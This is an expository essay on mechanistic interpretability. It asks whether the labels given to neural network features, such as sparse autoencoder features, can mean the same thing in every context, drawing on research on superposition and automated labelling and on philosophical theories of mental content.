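# Whether Labels on Neural Network Features Can Mean the Same Thing in Every Context

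## What a feature is, how it gets its label, and four kinds of context

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding its parts and working out how they interact. Because engineers do not choose what a network learns, researchers start without a list of these parts. In language models, the networks behind chatbots, they have looked for features more than any other kind of part. Features are internal units that are active on some inputs and inactive on the rest. A researcher, or more often a second language model, examines the inputs on which a feature is active and gives the feature a short label in ordinary language, such as "coffee" or "Arabic text". Millions of features now have such labels.

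Researchers tend to use these labels as if they applied in every context, but whether they do is an open question. A feature could activate on coffee in one text and on something unrelated in another. It could also push the output in different directions in different texts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a case of the first problem, where the same feature activates on unrelated things.

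### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for which token comes next. To write a sentence, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

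The layers lie between the tokens and the logits. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in large models has thousands of entries. Each layer then computes new vectors from the current ones and adds the results to them. The layer's attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, so after a few layers the vector at "bank" in "river bank" also contains information about rivers. The layer's multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately with a large set of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the simplest design, outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

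Researchers call the running total of all these additions the residual stream. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into logits. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that some part of the network produces on a given input.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious units to label, and some are easy to label. Image classifiers, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text. No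 short label covers this neuron because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. A unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, that is, its own pattern across many neurons. A space with 500 dimensions can hold only 500 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold far more at nearly right angles. If the network uses these extra directions, most neurons help represent many concepts, so each one looks polysemantic on its own. The overlap between directions also causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, others whose directions overlap with it appear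 to be slightly present too.

To see when this tradeoff is worthwhile, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five artificial input properties into two numbers and then recover them. The network encoded only the two most important properties when the properties were usually present, but it encoded all five when each was rare enough.

A short calculation shows why rarity helps. If the five directions have equal length and are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When one property is fully present, each neighbour receives a false signal of about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every signal and setting negative results to zero. But if two properties that are not neighbours are present together, the direction between them receives a false signal from both, and the total of 0.62 survives the subtraction.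 The two true signals partly cancel each other, fall to 0.19 and are removed. The network then outputs a signal for the absent property and none for the two that are present. When properties are rare, these collisions are also rare, and the network does better on average by accepting them.

The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only in A, the network predicts A perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the network always guesses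 between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron, even though this network has no superposition. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that standard measurements count a neuron as polysemantic even when it merely responds to a word form with two meanings, such as "bank". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

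### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts correspond to directions and not to neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the first half, the encoder, computes

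$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector at one token. The encoder first subtracts $b_d$, a learned baseline, so that it works with differences from a typical activation. The matrix $W_e$ has one row per feature, and multiplying by it measures how far the vector points in each row's direction. The vector $b_e$ acts as a set of thresholds, one per feature. ReLU sets every negative result to zero. The output, $f$, is a list with one activation per feature, most of them zero.

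The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1 so that the size of the contribution lies entirely in $f$. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation, adds up the results and restores the baseline. Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss over a large set $X$ of activation vectors:

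$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser descriptions and worse reconstructions. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

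This loss has no term for a feature's meaning or for its effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues consider the second omission an advantage, because if a feature turns out to have a sensible effect, the autoencoder was not trained to produce that effect.

The researchers applied the method to a model with one layer and 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One feature they highlight is for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The feature raises the logits of Arabic characters. When the researchers ablated it, by subtracting its activation times its direction from $x$ and then running the rest of the model, the model predicted Arabic text less well.

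The label fits, with two reservations. Most of the weakest activations occur on non-Arabic text. And in a random sample, the feature was inactive on five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active instead. Bricken and colleagues respond to the first reservation that strong activations matter most, because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the logits grows roughly in proportion to its activation. They also acknowledge that they picked this feature because it was easy to check.

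Peng and colleagues review large evaluations in which simpler methods did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting a known concept or steering a model towards it. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Peng and colleagues argue that the technique is still valuable for discovering concepts that nobody had specified beforehand. If they are right, the labels matter more, because a researcher who did not choose the concept learns what it is from the label.

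### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can read through the activations of a hundred thousand features by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4 to write a description of every neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL. Researchers have since applied the procedure to sparse autoencoders. It has three steps, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) explain clearly in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

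The first step is to collect examples. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. Many labelling efforts keep only the texts on which the feature is most active.

The second step is to ask another language model to describe the feature. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One feature was active in phrases about returning, circling back, retreating and regression, and Llama described it in terms of words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Bricken and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude a more varied set of 49 examples: ten of the strongest activations, two from each of twelve weaker bands, five random texts, and ten in which the tokens that most activate the feature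 appeared with different text around them.

The third step is to score the label on texts that the labelling model has not seen. In the original method, simulation, a language model receives only the label and a new text and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Paulo and colleagues prefer tests that need less compute and treat the label as a classifier. Two of these tests are detection, in which the scoring model predicts which whole excerpts activate the feature, and fuzzing, in which it predicts whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature.

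Each step can produce a label that is wrong outside the examples. EleutherAI, an open research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall because it covers every case, but low precision because it also predicts activation on bus stops. The label "stop after don't" has high precision but misses the cases with "won't". The choice of examples affects the balance between precision and recall. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from the strongest examples tend to be specific but fail on the rest of the feature's activation range, while labels from examples across the whole range can become too vague to be useful.

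A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate label either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neuron labels written by GPT-4, all with a simulation score of at least 0.8. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the test strings that fitted its label, and the label covered 50% of the strings on which the neuron was active. This is partly because the original score used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", the random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the mistake rarely lowers the score. Neurons are harder to label than SAE features, but this weakness is in the scoring method.

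Researchers can also label a feature without using the texts that activate it. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts labels based on inputs with labels based on outputs, which researchers obtain by multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding and listing the tokens whose logits rise most. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert the direction into a language model and train the model to describe it in words. Labels based on inputs and outputs can differ. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but could not find a simple description of the inputs that activate it.

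### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is ambiguous because it can refer to something inside a network or something in the network's input. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams gives examples from two founding papers of the field. One refers to features connected by weights, which are inside the network, and also to neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are in the picture of the dog. The other describes a feature as the colour red or a dog's snout, and elsewhere as a direction in activation space.

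Philosophers of mind routinely distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, the lines on a map or a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a predator, a coastline or coffee. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the distinction because it separates the question of what a model represents from the question of which of its parts do the representing.

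Using "feature" for the vehicle and "concept" for the content also keeps the question of fixed labels from being trivial. If "the coffee feature" means whatever in the network represents coffee, then it represents coffee in every context by definition. But if it means a particular direction, such as number 3,450 in a certain dictionary, then whether that direction represents coffee in one context and something else in another is an empirical question.

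*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers apply the word "feature" to neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits. In a sparse autoencoder, a single feature has two directions: the encoder row, which determines when the feature is active, and the decoder column, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Liu and Deng (2026) therefore treat a feature as a pair in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* The two directions can differ considerably. When Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, the median cosine similarity between a feature's two directions was only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction.

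### Four kinds of context

People who say that a feature's meaning depends on context may have quite different things in mind.

Context may also mean the dataset from which somebody wrote the label. Paulo and colleagues examined a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9B. They found that 15% of the features were never active on 10 million tokens of one web corpus, compared with 1% on a corpus closer to the model's training data. A feature that looks dead or narrow in one collection of texts may be often active in another. Its label will reflect the collection the researcher used, because the evidence differs between collections even though the feature is the same.

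Another kind of context is the text around a token. Attention brings earlier words into the vector at the current position, so the same word can activate different features in different places. Bricken and colleagues mention "die", which is a definite article in German and a verb or a gaming cube in English. This alone is not evidence against fixed labels, because a label can include the surrounding text, so "die in German text" may describe its feature correctly everywhere. Fixed labels are harder to defend if the same feature is equally active in two texts but stands for different things in them.

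Another kind of context is the other features active at the same token. The decoder adds up all the active features, and later layers receive the total. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one dictionary for the word "the" in different settings, such as "the" in physics. They considered whether the model has a separate unit for each pairing or whether it combines a general "the" with a general "physics" and the autoencoder merges the two into one feature. If the model combines them, much of what it represents at that token depends on the combination, and a label for one of the combined features describes only part of it.

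Finally, context can mean the later computation that uses the feature. When OpenAI announced the first automatic labels, it noted that a neuron active on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both. Liu and Deng describe another possibility, in which a feature mainly changes where the next layer's attention heads attend and has no recognisable token in the input or output. A one-layer model has hardly any later computation, which is one reason to be careful about generalising from the Arabic feature to large models.

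### Three versions of the claim

The claim that a label is true of a feature in every context should also be split into separate claims. Bricken and colleagues come close to two of them when they list what makes a set of features useful. They say researchers should be able to describe when each feature is active, in terms that hold up on diverse data, and to describe its effects in a way that fits the first description.

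The activation claim is that the label predicts when the feature is active, everywhere. Huang and colleagues give it an exact form. Let $E$ be the label, $[\![E]\!]$ the set of strings that fit it, and $a(q)$ the activation of the unit on input $q$. The claim is that for every $q$ in a test set $Q$,

$$a(q) > 0 \ \text{ if and only if } \ q \in [\![E]\!]$$

This standard is strict, and the Arabic feature fails it both on its weak activations and on "al-". A defender of fixed labels can reasonably adopt a weaker version, in which the label has to be right only when the feature is strongly active, but that version doesn't apply to the remaining activations. The content of $Q$ matters as much as the threshold, because a claim that a label holds everywhere can only cover the contexts somebody has examined.

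The effect claim is that the label predicts what the feature does to the output in every context. Huang and colleagues test a demanding form of this claim by swapping activations between two runs of the model. For a neuron labeled "years", the test can use the prompt "The year after Y is", which the model completes correctly. The neuron's activation is recorded in a run on one year and put into a run on a different year. If the neuron carries the year through the computation, the second run should now produce the first run's answer. Huang and colleagues found no evidence of this in the neurons they tested.

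A less demanding test is whether the label helps a reader guess which tokens the feature makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues had a language model guess this from labels that Claude had written for their features. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for chance. Labels written mainly from inputs therefore carry some information about effects, at least in that small model.

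The content claim is that the feature represents the same thing whenever it is active. This view is called invariantism. The opposing view, contextualism, is that the same vehicle can have different contents on different occasions. No experiment tests the content claim directly, and its truth does not depend on the truth of the other two claims. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, the wrong thing has activated it, but most people would say that the alarm still signals fire. Similarly, a coffee feature that is active on coffins could be representing coffee, mistakenly. Conversely, the full-stop neuron's label could predict every activation perfectly while the neuron indicates a coming capital letter in one text and the end of another sentence in the next. Whether either description is correct depends on what gives a vehicle its content, and philosophers have several competing theories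 about that.

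## Theories of what gives a feature its content

A theory of content explains what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Philosophers developed the main theories for thoughts and words, and some have since applied them to neural networks. The theories differ on which facts would make "coffee" the right label for a feature and what would count as the feature misrepresenting something.

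### Whether an activation could have content by itself

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) tells the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The bank lets her watch the computation. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, means. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole assesses her.

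The bank may be wrong that the neuron has no meaning, but we can't tell what the neuron means from the number alone, because a network that predicts people's favourite films could produce the same number. A sparse autoencoder feature also has a direction, but a direction is only a longer list of numbers.

On one theory, an internal state represents something by resembling it, as a portrait resembles its sitter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a standard objection. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy played a part in producing it. A whole system of states can also resemble a whole domain in structure, for example if the distances between directions match the similarities between colours. But as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language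 Models*, such matches are easy to find anywhere, so a match gives states content only if the system's success depends on it. Content then depends on something beyond the vehicle, namely its use, so this view is a form of externalism in the broad sense, like all the theories below.

### Twin Earth and arthritis

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes the same as H₂O and fills the lakes. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and sensations. Yet Putnam holds that the word "water" applied only to H₂O on Earth and only to XYZ on Twin Earth, because the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the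 samples speakers point to, and which liquid that is doesn't depend on what they know. Similarly, Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, similarly argues that what a person believes depends partly on how their community uses words. A patient with many true beliefs about his arthritis also believes that it has spread to his thigh, which is false because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body, experiences and personal history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints. In that community the patient has no beliefs about arthritis, because neither he nor anyone he learned from uses the word to mean arthritis.

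If features get their content from the words in the training data, both arguments apply to them. Suppose people on Twin Earth use "coffee" for a drink made from a different plant, and their texts match ours letter for letter. The same training run would produce identical networks on both planets. The label "coffee" would be true of the feature on Earth and false of its double, even though every activation and ablation result would be the same. If the Earth feature were active on a text about the other drink, that would be an error, even if no reader could tell.

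Whether a network can inherit meaning in this way is disputed, even for the words it outputs. Millière and Buckner describe the main obstacle, which comes from Saul Kripke's theory of names. In this theory, a word refers through a chain of speakers leading back to an original naming, and each speaker must intend to use the word as the previous one did. It is unclear whether language models can have this intention. Some philosophers reply that a system built to reproduce patterns of use preserves reference without such intentions.

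Putnam's argument is less useful for a polysemantic unit. He assumes that the sample somebody points to is the same liquid as most of what speakers call "water". If the sample is gin, the definition no longer applies. The samples for a neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text are of different kinds, so "whatever is the same kind of thing as these" picks out nothing. A theory of such units has to explain which of the things that activate them count.

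### Information and the disjunction problem

Fred Dretske's theory begins with natural signs, such as smoke, which carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give his definition. A state $r$ carries the information that $p$ if and only if, given certain background conditions $k$,

$$P(p \mid r, k) = 1$$

The Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues fails this test because it is sometimes active on other text. Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability of $p$. The Arabic feature easily meets this weaker requirement, but a polysemantic neuron can also meet it for each thing it responds to.

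The theory also has to allow for mistakes, because a state that cannot be wrong barely counts as a representation. Jerry Fodor called this difficulty the disjunction problem. It arises most clearly for what he called the crude causal theory, which *Covariance II* describes as the view that a symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog with a neural state that is caused by flies and, occasionally, by bees. The causes fit the content "fly or bee" as well as they fit "fly", which is the content we would like to assign. If the state means "fly or bee", the frog is not mistaken when a bee causes it.

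The same problem arises with a coffee feature that is also active on coffins. The feature may represent coffee and misrepresent coffins, or it may represent coffee-or-coffins, in which case it is accurate both times and the label "coffee" is false. Any list of activating texts, however long, fits both descriptions. If disjunctions are allowed, every unit has some label that is true in every context, because a long enough disjunction covers everything that activates it. Invariantism would then be true, but useless to a researcher who wants a short label.

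Flies and bees look alike, but coffee and coffins have little in common except the first four letters of their names, which suggests that the feature might represent a string of letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar choice in vision. A dog causes an image on the retina, which causes a brain state, and a causal theory has to explain why that state represents the dog and not the image. For a language model that reads only text, the string is always a more direct cause of the feature's activation than the drink is.

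Philosophers have proposed several ways to separate the causes that determine content from the rest. One is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions, which rules out a fox that someone mistakes for a dog in fog. It doesn't rule out coffins, because a sentence about a coffin is a normal input. Fodor raised a further objection that bears directly on fixed labels. Even if a state means "dog" in good light, a theorist still has to explain why it doesn't mean something else in bad light.

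Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so it can misrepresent causes that appear later. But language models encounter both coffee and coffins during training. If the feature is active on both when training ends, then on this proposal it represents "coffee or coffins", and only unfamiliar kinds of text could produce an error.

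Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, identifies errors by comparing causal links. Foxes cause the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped. By this test, coffins are errors if the feature's response to them depends on its response to coffee. If the network learned the two responses separately, neither depends on the other, and the test gives no reason to count the coffins as errors.

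### Functions and Swampman

Teleosemantics ties a state's content to its function, or what it is supposed to do and not merely what it does. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have developed different versions, and Dretske also came to rely on functions. Feser (2010) discusses Dretske's example of bacteria that use internal magnets to find water without oxygen. If a bar magnet sends them the wrong way, their magnetic state still means that oxygen-free water lies in that direction, because its function is to indicate where such water is, so the state is false.

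Learning, like evolution, can give an internal state a function. In Dretske's account, as Stephen Stich summarises it, a state happens to indicate some condition, and conditioning then links the state to a movement because it indicates that condition. From then on, indicating the condition is the state's function. Training a network similarly strengthens internal states that help to lower the loss. On this view, the label "coffee" is true of a feature if training shaped the feature as it did because the feature carried information about coffee. Activation on coffins is then an error, however often it happens, provided it did nothing to lower the loss.

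On this view, some polysemantic activations are errors and others are not. In the one-neuron network that Bricken and colleagues imagined, training favours a neuron that activates in both situation A and situation B, because covering both lowers the loss. The neuron's function is to indicate A-or-B, so it makes no error in either situation. In superposition, however, a false signal from an overlapping direction raises the loss, so it is an error, even if the network does better on average with superposition than without it. Two units could therefore activate on the same texts but have different contents.

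Sparse autoencoders complicate this, because a feature has two training histories. The language model's training shaped the activations, and the autoencoder's training set the feature's direction. If the model doesn't use that direction, the feature may have a function in the autoencoder but none in the model. A label meant to explain the model's behaviour has to describe a function the feature has in the model.

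Functions can also be indeterminate, which *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes as one of the most important objections to the whole approach. The frog's state could have the function of indicating flies, small dark moving things or food, since these usually go together in the frog's natural environment. Neander bases the content on what the system that produces the state has the function of responding to, which for the frog is something small, dark and moving. Millikan bases it on the system that uses the state, which she calls the consumer. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by David Papineau, illustrates her approach with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls represent a leopard, an eagle and a snake respectively, because those are the circumstances in which each response helps the monkeys survive.

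The label for a coffee feature could depend on whether the feature's producer or its consumer determines its content. Earlier layers may activate the feature when the text mentions coffee, while later layers use it to predict words such as "cup" and "roast". If the producer determines the content, the feature represents that the text has mentioned coffee, and it is wrong when the text hasn't. If the consumer does, the feature represents that coffee-related words are likely to follow, and it is wrong when they are not.

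The best-known objection to teleosemantics comes from a story by Donald Davidson, which Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*. Lightning destroys Davidson's body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that it could not mean anything by its words, because it lacks the history that would give them meaning. Many philosophers find this conclusion incredible. Dan Ryder informally surveyed colleagues for *Teleosemantics and Swampman* and found that this objection was the most important thing keeping them from adopting teleosemantics.

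A swamp network would be one whose random starting weights happened to equal those of a fully trained model. It would produce the same text, and its coffee feature would pass every test that the original passes, but teleosemantics implies that the feature has no content and that its label is false. The case matters little in practice because nobody will ever come across such a network, but it shows that if teleosemantics is correct, examining weights and activations is never enough to confirm a label.

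Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend Shea's reply. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that its states acquire content as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. A swamp network with fixed weights would not learn in this way, so it would presumably remain without content until somebody trained it further. Millière and Buckner mention an alternative that Buckner proposed in 2021, on which content depends on the system's future rather than its past. On this view, a state represents whatever the system's own error correction would make it indicate more accurately. If further training would stop the coffee feature from activating on coffins, then its current activations on coffins are errors.

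### Roles and holism

Functional-role theories, which philosophers also call conceptual-role theories, identify a state's content with its relations to other states: what leads to it, what it leads to and what it combines with. Millière and Buckner describe how Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply this idea to language models. Piantadosi and Hill argue that words such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meaning even though there is no object to point to, so their meaning must come from their relations to other concepts, and text provides a lot of evidence about those relations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this approach internalist because it does not require contact with the world. For a single feature, however, the approach is still externalist, because the rest of the network lies outside the vehicle.

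On this theory, the label "coffee" is true if the feature's role is close enough to the role of the concept coffee. The feature should, for example, activate when a text mentions espresso and make words about caffeine more likely. A polysemantic unit has one complicated role that no ordinary word shares, so every short label for it is false. The theory has more trouble accounting for errors, because if the feature is regularly active on coffins, that is part of its role and therefore of its content. The theory needs some way to separate the role a state should play from the role it does play, and Millière and Buckner doubt that correlations learned from next-token prediction provide one.

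The standard objection is that the theory leads to holism. If a state's content is its relation to all the others, then changing any one state could change the content of all of them. Fine-tuning a model on chess would alter what its coffee feature means, and no feature in one model could mean exactly what a feature in another does. A defender can reply that contents only need to be similar, or that only some relations matter. Similar contents would justify using the same label for both models, but the defender then has to say how similar they must be. If only some relations matter, the defender needs a reason to count the coffee feature's relation to espresso but not its relation to chess.

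### Applying the theories to networks

Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems need an externalist theory of content, but that existing ones are too closely modelled on humans. They keep the general form of these theories and drop the human details. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history, in which training matched them to scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. But no assessor ever scored the neuron whose output was 13,483. The same is true of hidden features, so their content needs some other source.

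In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a system that processes only vectors derived from text could represent anything outside text. They compare this to Stevan Harnad's example of learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Their answer combines causal connections to the world, which run through the people who wrote the training data, with a history of selection. Training to predict the next token seems to select states only for tracking language. Fine-tuning on human preferences can also select them for producing true statements, which gives them a function that involves the world. If this is right, "talk of coffee" may be a more accurate label than "coffee" for a feature in a model that has only learned to predict text. The same feature could come to represent the drink after fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that cameras and bodies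 are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding.

A more practical approach is to ask what evidence would justify a label. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes that part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. He means representation in the sense that a variable in a scientific model represents mass, not in the sense of a mental state.

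Freiesleben finds that well-known evidence from image classifiers falls short. One method counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the image regions that activated it overlapped with the regions people had marked by as little as 4% (intersection over union). Even the best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units counted as airplane detectors. When a follow-up study removed units, performance on the relevant class fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case.

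The Arabic feature does better, since it is active on most Arabic text and ablating it makes the model worse at predicting Arabic. But Freiesleben's conditions don't solve the disjunction problem. As he words them, they require a unit to be active when the concept is present, but not to be inactive otherwise. A unit that responds to coffee and coffins, and that the model needs for both, therefore represents both concepts, and the conditions don't determine which label applies on a given occasion.

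Millière and Buckner describe similar conditions, which they call information and use, and add a way to look for errors. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. A researcher can check whether a probe reads the internal state as plural, and then change the state to singular. If the model now produces the correct verb, that is some evidence that the state had misrepresented the subject. The same test could be applied to a coffee feature that activates on "coffin". The activation looks like a mistake if it makes the model predict "espresso" after "the mourners carried the coffin" and turning the feature down corrects the prediction, but not if the model handles the sentence well and needs the feature to do so. Millière and Buckner stress that this test requires a theory of what the state is supposed to represent.

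There is evidence that different models arrange their activations in similar ways, so that inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in another. Some researchers take this as a sign that large models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to argue that a similar arrangement cannot show what any state represents, or distinguish a correct representation from an error. By the same reasoning, matching coffee features in two models would not prove that either represents coffee. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that chance correlations become more common as models grow and that much of the reported similarity disappears after correcting for them.

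Features may also have no content in any demanding sense. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes states that compress statistical patterns from states that a system uses in a way that is sensitive to what they are about. For the second kind, an error must count as a failure by the standards of the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. Wu argues that current theories, including teleosemantics, cannot explain how a system first acquires such states without assuming part of what they set out to explain. If features are only statistical codes, labels could still predict when they are active and what they do, but no feature would have the content its label attributes to it.

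### Why externalism does not entail contextualism

Since all these theories make content depend on something outside the feature, it is tempting to conclude that a feature's content must vary with context. That doesn't follow. Let $v$ be the vehicle, $h$ the training history and the world in which it took place, $w$ the weights of the trained network and $x$ the current input. A feature's content is then some function of these:

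$$c = F(v, h, w, x)$$

Externalism is the claim that $v$ alone does not determine $c$. Contextualism is the claim that there are two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, on both of which the feature is active, such that

$$F(v, h, w, x_1) \neq F(v, h, w, x_2)$$

Once training is over, $h$ and $w$ are the same for every input. If content depends on them and not on $x$, externalism is true and contextualism is false. Similarly, in Putnam's example, "water" means different things on two planets, but he insists that on Earth it applied to the same liquid in 1750 and in 1950. Holism doesn't change this, because a feature whose content depends on every weight still has the same content on every input while the weights stay fixed.

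Contextualism follows from externalism only with the further premise that content depends on something that varies between inputs to the same trained model, sometimes enough to change what an active feature represents. This could be the surrounding text, the other active features, or how later layers use the feature on that occasion. Smith's argument from use is meant to establish such a premise.

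Most of the theories can allow a feature's content either to stay fixed or to vary with context. In Dretske's definition, this depends largely on the background conditions $k$. A feature might be active on 900 mentions of coffee and 100 of coffins in the training data as a whole, but on 5 mentions of coffee and 45 of coffins in the obituaries. If $k$ covers all the training data, the probability of coffee given an activation is 0.9 everywhere. If $k$ includes the kind of text, the probability falls to 0.1 in obituaries, where the feature is better evidence of coffins. A functional-role theorist can likewise count a feature's use across all inputs, which gives it one content, or only its use on the present input, which may give it different contents on different inputs.

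Teleosemantics seems to favour invariantism, because a trained model's history is fixed. But training could have given a unit a conditional function, such as indicating coffee in recipes and coffins in obituaries. This would require later layers to use information about the kind of text to treat the same activation differently in the two cases.

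## Arguments that one feature can mean different things on different occasions

Decades before anyone labelled features in language models, cognitive scientists were arguing about whether a representation of coffee changes with its context. Connectionists modelled the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Their opponents defended the classical view that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols. On that view, a symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, argued that the networks he studied contain no such symbol.

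### Coffee in the context of a cup

In a 1984 debate, Zenon Pylyshyn, an opponent of Smolensky's, suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by taking its representation of a cup with coffee and subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee. Smolensky (1988), in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, carries out this subtraction on an imaginary network in which each unit stands for a small property of the scene. The cup with coffee activates units that include brown liquid with a flat top surface, brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, brown liquid touching porcelain, hot liquid, burnt odour, and upright container with a handle. The empty cup activates only the last of these six, so the subtraction leaves the other five.

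These five units represent coffee, but only as it is in a cup. Smolensky points out that a researcher could just as well start with a can of coffee, a tree with coffee or a man with coffee. Ground coffee in a can is not a hot liquid, and coffee on a tree is a berry, so each starting point gives a different pattern. The patterns overlap, which Smolensky compares to a family resemblance, so they have similar effects on the rest of the network. He argues that this rough similarity plays almost the same role in a network as an identical symbol does in a classical system.

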